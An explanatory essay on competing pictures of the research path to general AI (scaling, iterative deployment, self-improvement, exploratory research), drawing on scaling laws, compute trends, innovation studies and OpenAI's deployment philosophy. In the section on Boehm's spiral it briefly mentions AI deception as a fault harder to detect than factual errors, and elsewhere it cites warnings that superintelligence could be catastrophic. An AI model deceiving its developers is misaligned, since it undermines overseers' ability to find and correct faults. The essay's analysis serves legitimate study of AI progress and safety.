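# Linear, iterative and exploratory paths to general AI

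## What a picture of the research path claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Several of the largest AI companies aim to build it, and the people who plan for it have different pictures of how research will get there. On the scaling path, known methods lead to AGI if developers give them more computing power and data and keep refining them. On the iterative path, developers deploy a series of systems and use lessons from each to correct the next. Other researchers expect a self-improvement loop, in which AI speeds up AI research and the resulting better AI speeds it up further. On the exploratory path, reaching AGI takes methods that nobody has found yet, and the search includes detours and dead ends. Laboratories, governments and safety researchers rely on one of these pictures when they decide what to fund, regulate or test,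 often without saying which.

### The basic terms

Most of the argument concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict text, then tune it to answer questions, reason and act. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model.

A paradigm is the basic method that a field shares, and a paradigm shift replaces it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes the present paradigm in AI. Developers train a large network on human-written text by making it predict what comes next. They tune it in several further stages, some of which use reinforcement learning, which rewards the network for good results. Then they freeze its weights and let it use extra compute to work through a problem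 before it answers.

AGI is harder to define, and many of the definitions come from the companies that hope to build it. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) lists several. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind's definition is AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, which doesn't specify whether the human is average or the best in the field. Genewein and colleagues choose the median person. Leaked documents reportedly show that Microsoft and OpenAI once agreed on a threshold of $100 billion in profits. The researcher François Chollet would measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, arguing that a developer can get a high score on any known task with enough data and practice.

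These differences in definition affect the path to general AI as well as the goal. A company cannot reach a profit threshold without selling something, so a definition based on profit makes product releases part of the path. Under Chollet's definition, a system with an enormous stock of trained skills might represent little progress.

Superintelligence is AI that is well beyond the best people, or whole organisations of people, across most cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues require a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Vallotton (2025), in *Superintelligence*, an assessment for the Swiss defence department, defines it as AI that exceeds human cognitive abilities in every domain, and describes gradual progress from narrow AI to general AI to superintelligence. In practice these stages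 overlap, because current models already beat people at many tasks but fall short at others. As Genewein and colleagues point out, the first AGI will therefore already be superhuman in many respects.

### Four questions that people run together

Pictures of the research path differ first on whether researchers already have the method for building general AI. Someone who thinks they do sees the remaining work as a matter of engineering and money, while anyone who disagrees has to allow for a search of unknown length and cannot say much about what the finished system will look like.

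Whether capability rises smoothly or in jumps is a separate question from which path research takes. A discontinuity, a jump far larger than the earlier trend would predict, can come from a new method or from an old method at a scale where it suddenly becomes useful. Progress can also be smooth while methods change. In electric power generation, for example, a power station needed seven pounds of coal for a kilowatt-hour in 1910 and less than nine-tenths of a pound in the 1960s, thanks to a long series of little-known improvements in alloys, boilers and turbines.

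A picture of the research path also includes an assumption about whether developers learn from systems in use. Some faults show up only when large numbers of people rely on a product, so a developer who never releases anything has to find them some other way or miss them. Another assumption is whether AI itself does the research. If it does, the speed of research depends partly on the quality of the AI that research has already produced, which is true of very few technologies.

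A picture of the path is a bundle of answers to these four questions, and most of the bundles are half empty.

| Picture | Do researchers have the method? | Smooth rise or jumps? | Do developers learn from use? | Does AI do the research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling path | Yes | Usually smooth | Open | Open |
| Iterative path | Open | Usually small steps | Yes | Open |
| Self-improvement loop | Open | Accelerating, perhaps abruptly | Open | Yes |
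| Exploratory path | No | Often a jump, not always | Open | Open |

The blanks allow the paths to be combined. A laboratory could scale up a known method, sell each version, learn from its customers and give its own models a growing share of the research, which would put it on three of the four paths at once. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about the later path from AGI to superintelligence. They distinguish four routes (more scale, a new paradigm, large groups of cooperating AI agents, and AI that improves AI), and they expect progress on several at once, with gains on one helping the others. Genewein's shorter essay, *What comes after AGI?* (2026), keeps the same four routes.

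Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2030, give or take a year, according to the newsletter article *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*. He also thinks it may need one or two more big breakthroughs in areas such as memory and continual learning, the ability to go on learning after training has ended. These two views are compatible if researchers find any missing methods quickly.

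Other mixtures are less consistent. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes complains about colleagues who expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence. When he asks them directly, they readily agree that the algorithms might change on the way, but they answer every other question about the future of AI as though no such change will come. Byrnes guesses, without a survey, that more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance belong to this group. He also has a side in the dispute, since he expects superintelligence to come from a quite different, brain-like kind of AI. But the inconsistency he describes is easy to fall into, because it is hard to plan for a change of method, and people tend to forget the possibility once they start planning.

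### Where the vocabulary comes from

Economists and engineers argued about the path research takes long before anyone applied the argument to AGI. For decades after the Second World War, the usual account of innovation was the linear model, in which research leads to development, development to production, and production to marketing. Writers commonly trace it to Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research and whose 1945 report to the president, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, argued that new technology depends on basic science. The report contains only the rudiments of the model. The model was politically useful because it implied that a government that wants new products should pay for research.

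Stephen Kline and Nathan Rosenberg's main complaint about the linear model, in *An Overview of Innovation* (1986), was that it has no way back from a later stage to an earlier one. In their view nobody gets a design right the first time, so sales figures, test failures and user complaints are part of the work. Their best example is the early jet airliner. Britain's Comet flew commercially before any American rival, but the American aircraft won the market soon after they appeared. Boeing's 707 outsold the competing DC-8 partly because Boeing quickly corrected its first misjudgements about size and range.

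They also denied that research usually comes first. Engineers start from a design and draw on what they already know. When that fails, they ask colleagues, then search the literature, then consult specialists, and they have reason to begin new research only if none of these helps. People invented the bicycle and improved it for a century without an accepted theory of why it stays upright when ridden.

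Kline and Rosenberg's replacement, the chain-linked model, keeps a central chain that runs from a possible market through design, testing and production to sale. It adds feedback from each stage to earlier ones, including from users to the next round of design. Science lies alongside the whole chain instead of at its head, and engineers turn to it wherever they get stuck. Innovation also contributes to science, because design problems lead to new research and new instruments make new science possible.

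It is debatable how far this applies to AGI. Kline and Rosenberg wrote about commercial products and expressly left out military ones, where performance matters more than price. A laboratory that pursues AGI for its own sake, with investors willing to wait, may resemble a military project more than an airline supplier. Their argument applies most directly to learning from use. They also accepted that research sometimes leads to a revolutionary innovation, such as the laser or the semiconductor, so their account includes the exploratory picture too.

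The word "linear" has caused confusion in the move from innovation studies to AI. In the linear model, it describes stages that follow a fixed order with no way back, while in talk about AI it usually describes the shape of a graph. Lance Eliot, a columnist for Forbes, used it in the second sense in 2025, when he listed seven shapes that the course to AGI might take: a steady line, an S-curve that flattens and then picks up again, a "hockey stick" with a slow start and a steep finish, an erratic ramble, a sudden "moonshot" leap, endless muddling without arrival, and a dead end. The list covers the question about smoothness and jumps in some detail and usefully includes the possibility of never arriving, but it leaves out the other three questions because it classifies only shapes. A hockey stick, for example, could come from a newly discovered method or from AI that has begun to speed up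 research, and a government would want to prepare differently for the two.

### One course of research, 2012 to 2024

The years between 2012 and 2024 are a fair test of the four questions, because people cite them to support opposite pictures of the research path.

The research path looks straight when plotted by compute on a logarithmic chart, where each equal step up is a tenfold increase. Genewein and colleagues put the growth of compute in the largest training runs at about fourfold a year over the past decade, and growth at a steady rate makes a straight line on such a chart. Twelve years of growth at this rate would multiply compute nearly 17 million times.

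The same course changes direction several times when it is listed by method. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a neural network that recognised objects in photographs, in an annual contest. They had trained it on hand-labelled photographs for less than a week, using two graphics cards made for video games. In 2017 a team at Google working on translation published the transformer, a network design that relates every word in a passage to every other word at once. The leading earlier designs had read one word at a time, which made poor use of chips that do many calculations in parallel. Developers then trained transformers to predict large amounts of ordinary text, mostly without hand-made labels. By 2022 OpenAI was tuning these models with people's ratings of their answers. In 2024 the company released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, which it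 had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names four drivers of progress that were all still working in October 2026: pretraining (the stage where a model learns by predicting large amounts of data), reinforcement learning, extra compute when the model is used, and the software that lets a model act as an agent. A plan made in 2012 from AlexNet's ingredients alone would have included none of them.

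Whether researchers already had the method in 2012 depends on how coarsely one describes it. "Train a large neural network on a great deal of data, adjusting it bit by bit to reduce its errors" fits AlexNet and o1 equally well, and a supporter of the scaling path will say that the rest is detail. Genewein and colleagues lend this view some support. The compute needed to match AlexNet's 2012 score has fallen about threefold a year, and they attribute efficiency gains largely to the accumulation of many small changes and less to breakthroughs like the transformer, but researchers still had to find each small change.

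Supporters of the exploratory path have a stronger reply, that compute kept growing steadily because researchers changed direction in time. If the older networks, which processed text word by word, had stopped improving, investors might not have paid for ever larger ones. The other side answers that with so much money and so many chips available, someone would soon have found a substitute for the transformer. The compute record fits both accounts, and we can't rerun history to test them.

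The straight line also shows what developers put in, and their results improved less evenly. AlexNet's error rate in the 2012 contest was about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up, a jump by the standards of that contest. Genewein and colleagues take seriously the possibility that some such jumps come from how researchers score the results. If a test gives credit only for a perfect ten-step answer, a model that improves steadily at each step will score almost nothing for a long time, and then its score will climb steeply.

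Learning from use began partway along the path. AlexNet and the original transformer were research results with no customers to learn from. In 2020 OpenAI offered its model GPT-3 only through a controlled online service. Fletcher and Vu Khan treat this as a branching point, because the company could now set prices and limits, respond to misuse and record what people did with the model. Two years later, when OpenAI tuned its models with human ratings, it drew on requests users had submitted through the service. Fletcher and Vu Khan suspect that the chat format then helped shape the goal itself, by teaching the public to take fluent conversation for general intelligence. They offer this as a hypothesis and have no measurements to support it.

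People did nearly all of the research throughout the period. A modest form of the self-improvement loop may have begun towards the end, since Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that reasoning models already help to produce or select the training data for their successors. The twelve years behind the line show what human researchers achieved with growing amounts of compute. They provide almost no evidence about how fast research goes when AI does a large part of it, which matters when extending the line beyond 2024.

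## Scaling up known methods

Supporters of the scaling path rely on three premises. The first is that effective compute determines a model's capability. Effective compute is compute adjusted for better algorithms, so a method twice as efficient counts as twice the compute. The second is that effective compute will keep growing fast. The third is that today's models fall short of people only in degree, so further scaling will close the gap. If all three are true, AGI will arrive when effective compute passes some threshold, and the main uncertainty is where that threshold lies.

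The outlook owes much to "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton reviewed seventy years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers improved their programs for a while by building in their own knowledge of the subject, but more general programs that could use extra computing power then overtook them. Robotics may be the next case. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is a general model that can carry out some robot tasks for which the company never explicitly trained it. According to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, it beat most systems built specifically to control robots on a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot.

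### How prediction error falls with scale

Scaling laws are the best evidence that scale has predictable returns. Researchers fit these formulas to the results of many training runs to relate a model's error to its size, amount of training data or compute. The error is usually the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it did not see in training. Raising e (about 2.72) to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

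In an early and influential version, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated that loss falls as compute rises, but only as the 0.052 power of compute. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving it takes some 600,000 times the compute. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, separated the effect of model size from the effect of data:

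L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Researchers estimate the constants E, A, B, a and b from training runs. A/N^a is the error that comes from a model being too small, and B/D^b is the error that comes from too little data. E is the lowest loss any model could reach, and it is above zero because earlier words never completely determine what a writer will put next.

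The constants that Hoffmann's team published fit the team's own results poorly. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt by other researchers, refitted the formula to 240 of the original runs and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. If the original constants had been the best fit, the chance of so large a disagreement would have been below one in 10^35.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If a developer starts with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, then raises both tenfold three times, each training run takes a hundred times as much compute as the one before.

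| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (operations) | Predicted loss | Fall from previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.530 | |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 2.131 | 0.399 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.955 | 0.176 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.878 | 0.077 |

Every hundredfold increase in compute removes a little over half of the remaining distance to the floor, so each successive increase brings a smaller improvement. Perplexity falls from about 12.6 in the top row to 6.5 in the bottom row, which uses a million times the compute. With unlimited parameters and data, it would still be about 6.2.

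The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter in the table also comes from Hoffmann's team, who concluded that developers should increase model size and data together. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) repeated the analysis with three different counts of the models' parameters and got about 20 each time. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) still used the formula in September 2026. But the formula's constants are specific to one training recipe and one mix of text. A better recipe has different constants and a lower curve. Genewein and colleagues also caution that scaling laws have proved reliable over a limited range, and that simple ones break down in some cases.

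### From lower error to ability

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He measured it on the company's internal code, so the figures aren't comparable with those in the table above. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason productively step by step. OpenAI began to get groundbreaking results in mathematics when it moved to a model at about 0.76.

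Pretraining loss has recently been falling faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the loss curve. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. The machine learning researcher Raschka (2026) took the data as confirmation of the claim in his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

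A steeper curve is compatible with the law of diminishing returns, because the law describes what happens when a developer scales up one recipe. Pachocki credits the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, so OpenAI has probably improved its recipe as well as scaled it up. The steepening could also be partly an artefact. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this. Mowshowitz doubts it but grants that the test text was small. By Anthropic's own measurements, its loss has also fallen over the years, so the progress itself is probably real.

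The abilities a model will have at a given loss are much harder to predict. Pachocki says that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the curve, and he can't name the ones he expects between 0.68 and 0.70. Loss is an average over every token in the test text, including many dull ones, while success on a hard problem can depend on a few tokens. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) already described loss as an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks.

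To measure ability more directly, the research group Epoch AI combines scores on many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, with 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 150 for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling paper and by now Anthropic's chief science officer, set loss against an in-house version of this index. Loss does help to forecast a model's strength straight after pretraining, writes Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

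| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, yet it scored 12 points below o3. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Reinforcement learning and reasoning before answering account for most of these gaps, and neither lowers the loss. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from other sources.

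A supporter of the claim that capability follows from effective compute can answer that reinforcement learning and long answers use compute too. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training have begun to overtake general pretraining in compute use. It is reasonable to widen "effective compute" to cover all of this, but the wider the term gets, the closer the claim comes to being true by definition. If every improvement counts as extra effective compute because it raises capability, no evidence could count against the claim. To be testable, the claim must specify how much capability each tenfold increase in effective compute adds, and that rate must hold from one year to the next.

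The capability gained from each tenfold increase in effective compute has not stayed constant so far. In a September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that the best index score rose by about 6 points a year among models without reasoning, and by 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Unless growth in effective compute more than doubled on a logarithmic scale at the same time, each tenfold increase began to add much more capability than before. Faster gains favor an earlier arrival of AGI, but a forecast that extended the earlier trend would have badly underestimated later scores.

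The newer line has held up better. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Extended to that week, the September trend gives 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to about 174. The score is therefore at the upper edge of the range expected from steady progress, but one model's result is weak evidence of a further acceleration.

Genewein and colleagues leave open whether exponential growth in effective compute leads to linear growth in capability, exponential growth, or something in between. The answer depends partly on how capability is measured. The index rises by roughly equal steps each year. METR's time horizon measures how long a human takes to do the software tasks that a model completes half of the time, and it has doubled roughly ten times, from about a minute to sixteen hours. For its April 2026 report on acceleration,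 Epoch AI had to take the logarithm of the time horizon to get something close to a straight line. Progress across the same models therefore looks linear on one scale and exponential on the other, and neither scale has a defined level for AGI.

### How fast effective compute grows

Genewein and colleagues estimate the annual growth of effective compute by multiplying three rates. Better hardware has multiplied compute per dollar by 1.5 each year for six decades. Investment in hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the past decade. Better algorithms save a further factor of 3 each year. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10.

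Growth of ten times a year compounds to a thousandfold in three years and ten-billionfold in ten. The paper calls its figure conservative, and each factor is uncertain. One newer estimate of algorithmic progress is 6 times a year instead of 3, which would raise the combined growth to 22.5 times a year.

Investment has to slow down first. A $1 billion budget that grows 2.5-fold a year reaches nearly $100 billion in five years and $9.5 trillion in ten. If spending stayed level, progress in hardware and algorithms would still combine for a 4.5-fold gain each year, which the paper puts at 4 or more. A thousandfold increase would then take five years instead of three. The paper applies the fourfold rate to the cost of running a fixed AI workload, which would fall from $1 billion today to about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

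The calculation treats the three factors as independent, but they probably aren't. Researchers need hardware to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so a stall in spending might also lower the factor of 3. AI that does research could raise it.

Energy and building sites limit some companies more than money does. In a study commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI extended the trends in compute, power and data to 2030 and judged that developers could probably overcome the bottleneck in each. The study did not account for the votes of November 2026, when about 38 of 44 local limits on American data centres passed, according to the unofficial count in *AI data center limits pass as voters reshape the buildout* (Linford, 2026). Goldman Sachs has warned that temporary bans could affect 45% of planned capacity in the United States. Companies can build elsewhere, so such bans are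 more likely to delay growth and make it more expensive than to end it.

The best models also need less compute than outsiders tend to assume. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports a December disclosure by Anthropic's chief architect that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. The bottom row of the table of predicted losses is at about 10^26 operations. This leaves room to scale up further before physical limits matter, and it suggests that much of the recent progress came from better methods and data.

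### When the text runs out

Larger models need more data, and the supply of human-written text is limited. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust the stock of high-quality text later this decade. Suppose a developer reaches the bottom row of the table and can find no more than 20 trillion tokens. The data term in the formula then stays at 0.028 whatever the size of the model, so even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.846, against 1.878 for the trillion-parameter model. Increasing the model's size could therefore close only slightly more than half of the remaining distance to the floor.

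One reply is that models can generate data themselves. But a model that learns from its own output can degenerate by copying and amplifying its mistakes. Genewein and colleagues think it is unclear whether an AGI-level model would still have this problem, since it might produce material better than its usual answers by searching through many attempts or running accurate simulations.

Developers can also train a model by reinforcement learning on simulated tasks, which requires no new human text. This method suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a proof or run the code. It is harder to apply to legal strategy or managing a company, where scoring the model's work reliably is expensive and may take years.

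Developers can also spend more compute when the model answers. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly equal loss, and the index gap between them came from practice and longer reasoning together. Since both raise ability without lowering the loss, the data term in the formula does not limit them directly. However, a developer pays for training only once, but pays for long reasoning with every question.

### Whether more compute supplies what is missing

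An older objection to the bitter lesson is that plain brute force fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess. Genewein and colleagues raise it in response to the idea that intelligence is at heart a search through possible moves, plans or explanations, so more compute means more intelligence. A chess position allows about 35 legal moves on average, so looking one move further ahead means examining about 35 times as many positions. With a thousand times the compute, a program could look less than two moves further ahead. On a problem whose difficulty doubles with each added item, the same increase would allow about ten more items. Chess programs became strong largely by evaluating positions without playing them out and dropping unpromising lines early.

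Sutton's argument holds up fairly well against this objection because it covers learning as well as search. A large network can learn the judgement that makes search efficient, and its judgement improves with more training. The objection does count against the idea that compute works however it is used, since someone had to devise the learning methods that turn compute into judgement.

It is less certain that today's models fall short only in degree. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement in the field that the current approach will not reach AGI unchanged. Researchers are trying to add continual learning, much longer memory and sound decision-making over long tasks. Genewein and colleagues class these additions as evolutions of the present paradigm because large communities already work on them with frontier models. They reserve "paradigm shift" for something like a completely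 new architecture or way of training.

Learning from experience is the most awkward case for scaling. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models get better at a hard task with repeated attempts. The models struggled, whereas a person who plays the same game for a few evenings usually improves. If models can absorb lessons only when a developer retrains them, it isn't clear that a bigger model would fix this, and some researchers take poor generalisation of this kind as a reason to look for new methods.

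Supporters of scaling can cite the development of reasoning models. According to Pachocki, better pretraining had made GPT-4 good at step-by-step reasoning, and OpenAI then trained specifically for that ability to build its reasoning models. A weak form of learning from experience could also emerge from better pretraining, and further training could then strengthen it. This is a guess based on a single precedent, though an important one.

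The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that many of the gains in early 2026 probably came from symbolic tools, such as code interpreters, automatic checking and the surrounding software that directs the model, rather than from scale. That is evidence against relying on scale alone, but hardly against the broader path of scaling up known methods, because the tools are known methods too. His complaint about reliability is more serious. METR's time horizon requires success only half of the time, and it covers only software. As Marcus acknowledges, the curve for 80% success has the same general shape at a much lower level, so reliability seems to be improving with a lag. There is no comparable curve for 95% or 99% success, which many jobs would require.

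### A plateau short of AGI

Genewein and colleagues think the current pace could last at least until the end of the decade, but that the present paradigm could equally well reach its limits by then. Investment might level off before anyone finds a substitute for new text, or models might keep getting better at everything except the few abilities that AGI still requires. Either would lead to a lasting plateau, with systems that are superhuman at many tasks but unable to take over most others.

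People have had reason to suspect a plateau before. GPT-4 scored 126.2 on Epoch AI's index in March 2023, and nearly a year passed before Claude 3 Opus beat it with 126.5. Scores then climbed quickly. OpenAI's pretraining loss stayed nearly flat for much longer, but reasoning models kept the index rising, and in 2026 the loss began to fall again. Someone who watched only one of these measures would have wrongly concluded that progress had stopped.

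The floor in the scaling formula will make a real plateau hard to recognise. Pachocki says that nobody knows how much of OpenAI's test text is inherently unpredictable. He expects loss to fall more slowly near the floor, while each small improvement brings a larger increase in intelligence. He may be right, because once a model has learned the easy patterns, predicting the rest should require deeper understanding. But the curve would also flatten if a laboratory's progress had really stalled, and only tests of ability could distinguish the two cases.

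The leading laboratories show no sign of a plateau at the end of 2026. Anthropic's published data include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors, and 机器之心 reports that it scores well above Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's capability index.

Even if AI stopped becoming more capable soon, its existing abilities would keep getting cheaper to use. Genewein and colleagues call the outcome cognitive industrialization, in which the mental work that AI can already do becomes a cheap, standard commodity, much as machine work did in the nineteenth century. Cheaper copies would not make any single model more intelligent. To reach AGI, researchers would need a new method, or a way to organise many models so that together they can do what none can do alone.

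## Releasing systems in steps and learning from each

Developers can learn little about a particular model's faults from a curve of rising capability. On the iterative path, they build a system, test it, release it, watch how it fails, correct what they can, and begin the next system with what they have learned. A company can release a model first to a few of its own staff, then to selected customers, then to the public, and it can withdraw the model at any stage. Some corrections repair the system already in use, for instance through retraining or a new monitor, while others only change how developers build and test its successor.

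Kline and Rosenberg had already used airliners to make the commercial case for releasing systems in steps. The safety case is more contested. Its supporters think people can learn to manage powerful AI by managing weaker AI first. Critics answer that experience with weak systems is poor preparation for the first system that could do irreversible harm.

### Boehm's spiral

Software engineers argued about how to work in steps long before AI companies did. *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement* (Boehm, 1988) describes the earliest method, code-and-fix, in which programmers wrote some code and then fixed its problems. After enough fixes, the code was so poorly structured that each further fix was expensive. In the waterfall model, by contrast, a team first wrote complete specifications, then moved through design, coding and testing in order, with only short steps back. This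 suited compilers and secure operating systems. For interactive programs, it led teams to write long specifications of things they barely understood, and then a lot of unusable code.

Barry Boehm, an engineer at the American defence contractor TRW, proposed a spiral instead. At the start of each turn, the team lists its objectives, possible ways to reach them, and constraints such as cost and schedule. It compares the options and identifies the uncertainties most likely to make the project fail. It then tries to resolve these cheaply with a prototype, simulation, user survey or other check. The largest remaining risk determines what the team does next. For example, the team builds another prototype if users may hate the interface, or writes detailed specifications if the parts may not fit together. Each turn ends with a review, where everyone with a stake in the product decides whether to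 commit to the next turn or stop.

*Spiral Development* (Boehm, 2000) describes a contract from the early 1980s in which TRW and a government customer agreed that a large information system would respond in under a second. The requirements ran to 2,000 pages before the designers found that only a custom system costing nearly $100 million could respond that fast. They then built a prototype and learned that a four-second response, which a $30 million system could deliver, would satisfy users 90% of the time. A spiral process would have started with the prototype, because nobody had checked whether the one-second response was affordable or necessary.

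Boehm called processes that repeat without this search for risk "hazardous spiral look-alikes". His examples include a first version whose design cannot support later ones, and an impeccable plan with no commitment to manage the risks it lists. By this standard, a company that releases a model every few months and fixes whatever users complain about is doing code-and-fix. To follow a spiral, it would have to identify the most serious risks before each release, test for them, and be willing to stop.

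The method depends on people judging risk well. Boehm warned that an inexperienced team may work out the easy parts in detail and leave the dangerous parts vague, so it seems to make progress while heading for disaster. AI developers face the same temptation, because factual errors and rude answers are much easier to count than deception.

Boehm also recommended choosing the amount of testing that minimizes total risk exposure. Risk exposure is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. More testing lowers the exposure from defects but raises the exposure from reaching the market late. The best amount of testing is much smaller for an internet start-up than for a nuclear power plant.

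The rule works when one organisation bears both losses, but an AI company may not bear both. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, an expected loss of $100 million. Another month of testing would halve that chance but cost the developer $20 million in sales. The testing is worth the cost overall because it prevents $50 million of expected damage. But a developer that would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage would expect to save just $5 million by testing, so it does better by releasing at once.

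### OpenAI's two worlds

OpenAI set out an early version of the iterative path in a 2023 plan for AGI. It would deploy weaker systems first and learn from experience with them, to minimise situations where there is only one chance to get things right. A gradual transition would also give governments and the public time to adapt. OpenAI said it would significantly change course if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted, but it did not name a measurement for detecting such a shift.

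Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* added a theory that contrasts two worlds. In a discontinuous world, AI systems go from solving toy problems to changing the world in a single moment. Developers can only practise for that moment, so they treat present systems with much more caution than their abilities seem to call for. In a continuous world, the first AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so deployment helps safety. OpenAI writes that it used to hold the first view and now holds the second.

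Continuous progress can still be extremely fast, as MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* points out. The response gives the opinion of one researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. OpenAI expects AGI to make the world more different from today's than today's is from the 1500s, with the effects starting within a few years. Being able to predict an upheaval doesn't make it manageable. The researcher reads OpenAI's forecast as centuries of change within a few years, which slightly overstates the case, since OpenAI dated only the beginning. But OpenAI does need progress slow enough to learn from, and continuous progress isn't necessarily that slow.

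OpenAI cites its release of GPT-2 as an example of caution suited to a discontinuous world. GPT-2, a language model from February 2019, could write several coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. The company at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse, then released a partial version, and the full one months later. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, took part in the discussions about that release and disputes the company's account. According to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Brundage argues that the release foreshadowed iterative deployment because OpenAI released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each one. He also says that none of the caution assumed AGI would arrive suddenly.

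The sequence of releases supports Brundage, since a staged release is a form of iteration whatever its motive. The lack of any disaster afterwards doesn't show that the caution was a mistake. OpenAI accepted a delay of some months to find out how people would use a new kind of model, which it could not have known in advance. Brundage worries more about the burden of proof. He thinks that under the company's new account, concerns look alarmist and delaying a release requires overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. The MIRI researcher wants the burden reversed, so that a company that thinks its product could cause human extinction has to demonstrate that it won't.

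### Small steps and visible failures

The safety argument for the iterative path has five premises:

1. Each system is only a small step beyond the one before.
2. Its failures show, in testing or in use.
3. People survive the failures and can still correct the system.
4. The lessons carry over to the next, stronger system.
5. The developer acts on them.

The argument needs all five at every release, including the last ones before superintelligence.

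Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, doubts that the steps are small enough. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes, and that some of OpenAI's systems may differ a lot from anything it has deployed before. A supporter can reply that developers partly control the size of the steps, since they can release more often or give a new model to a few people first. OpenAI's 2025 statement allows for deploying an AI only in restricted settings or to trusted users, or even releasing only the tools it has made while keeping the AI itself inside the company.

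The speed of progress matters as well as the size of each step, because a lesson comes too late if much stronger systems are already in use. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index has recently risen by about 14 points a year. If developers need three months to find a fault, the best model gains 3.5 points in that time, which is a modest step. If AI research made the score rise ten times faster, the best model would gain 35 points in the same three months, well above the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The iterative path therefore depends on developers finding faults faster whenever progress speeds up.

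The best argument that failures will show up after release is the scale of use. A fault that occurs in one task in a million has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 10,000 tasks. If customers give the model ten million tasks a day, the fault occurs about ten times a day.

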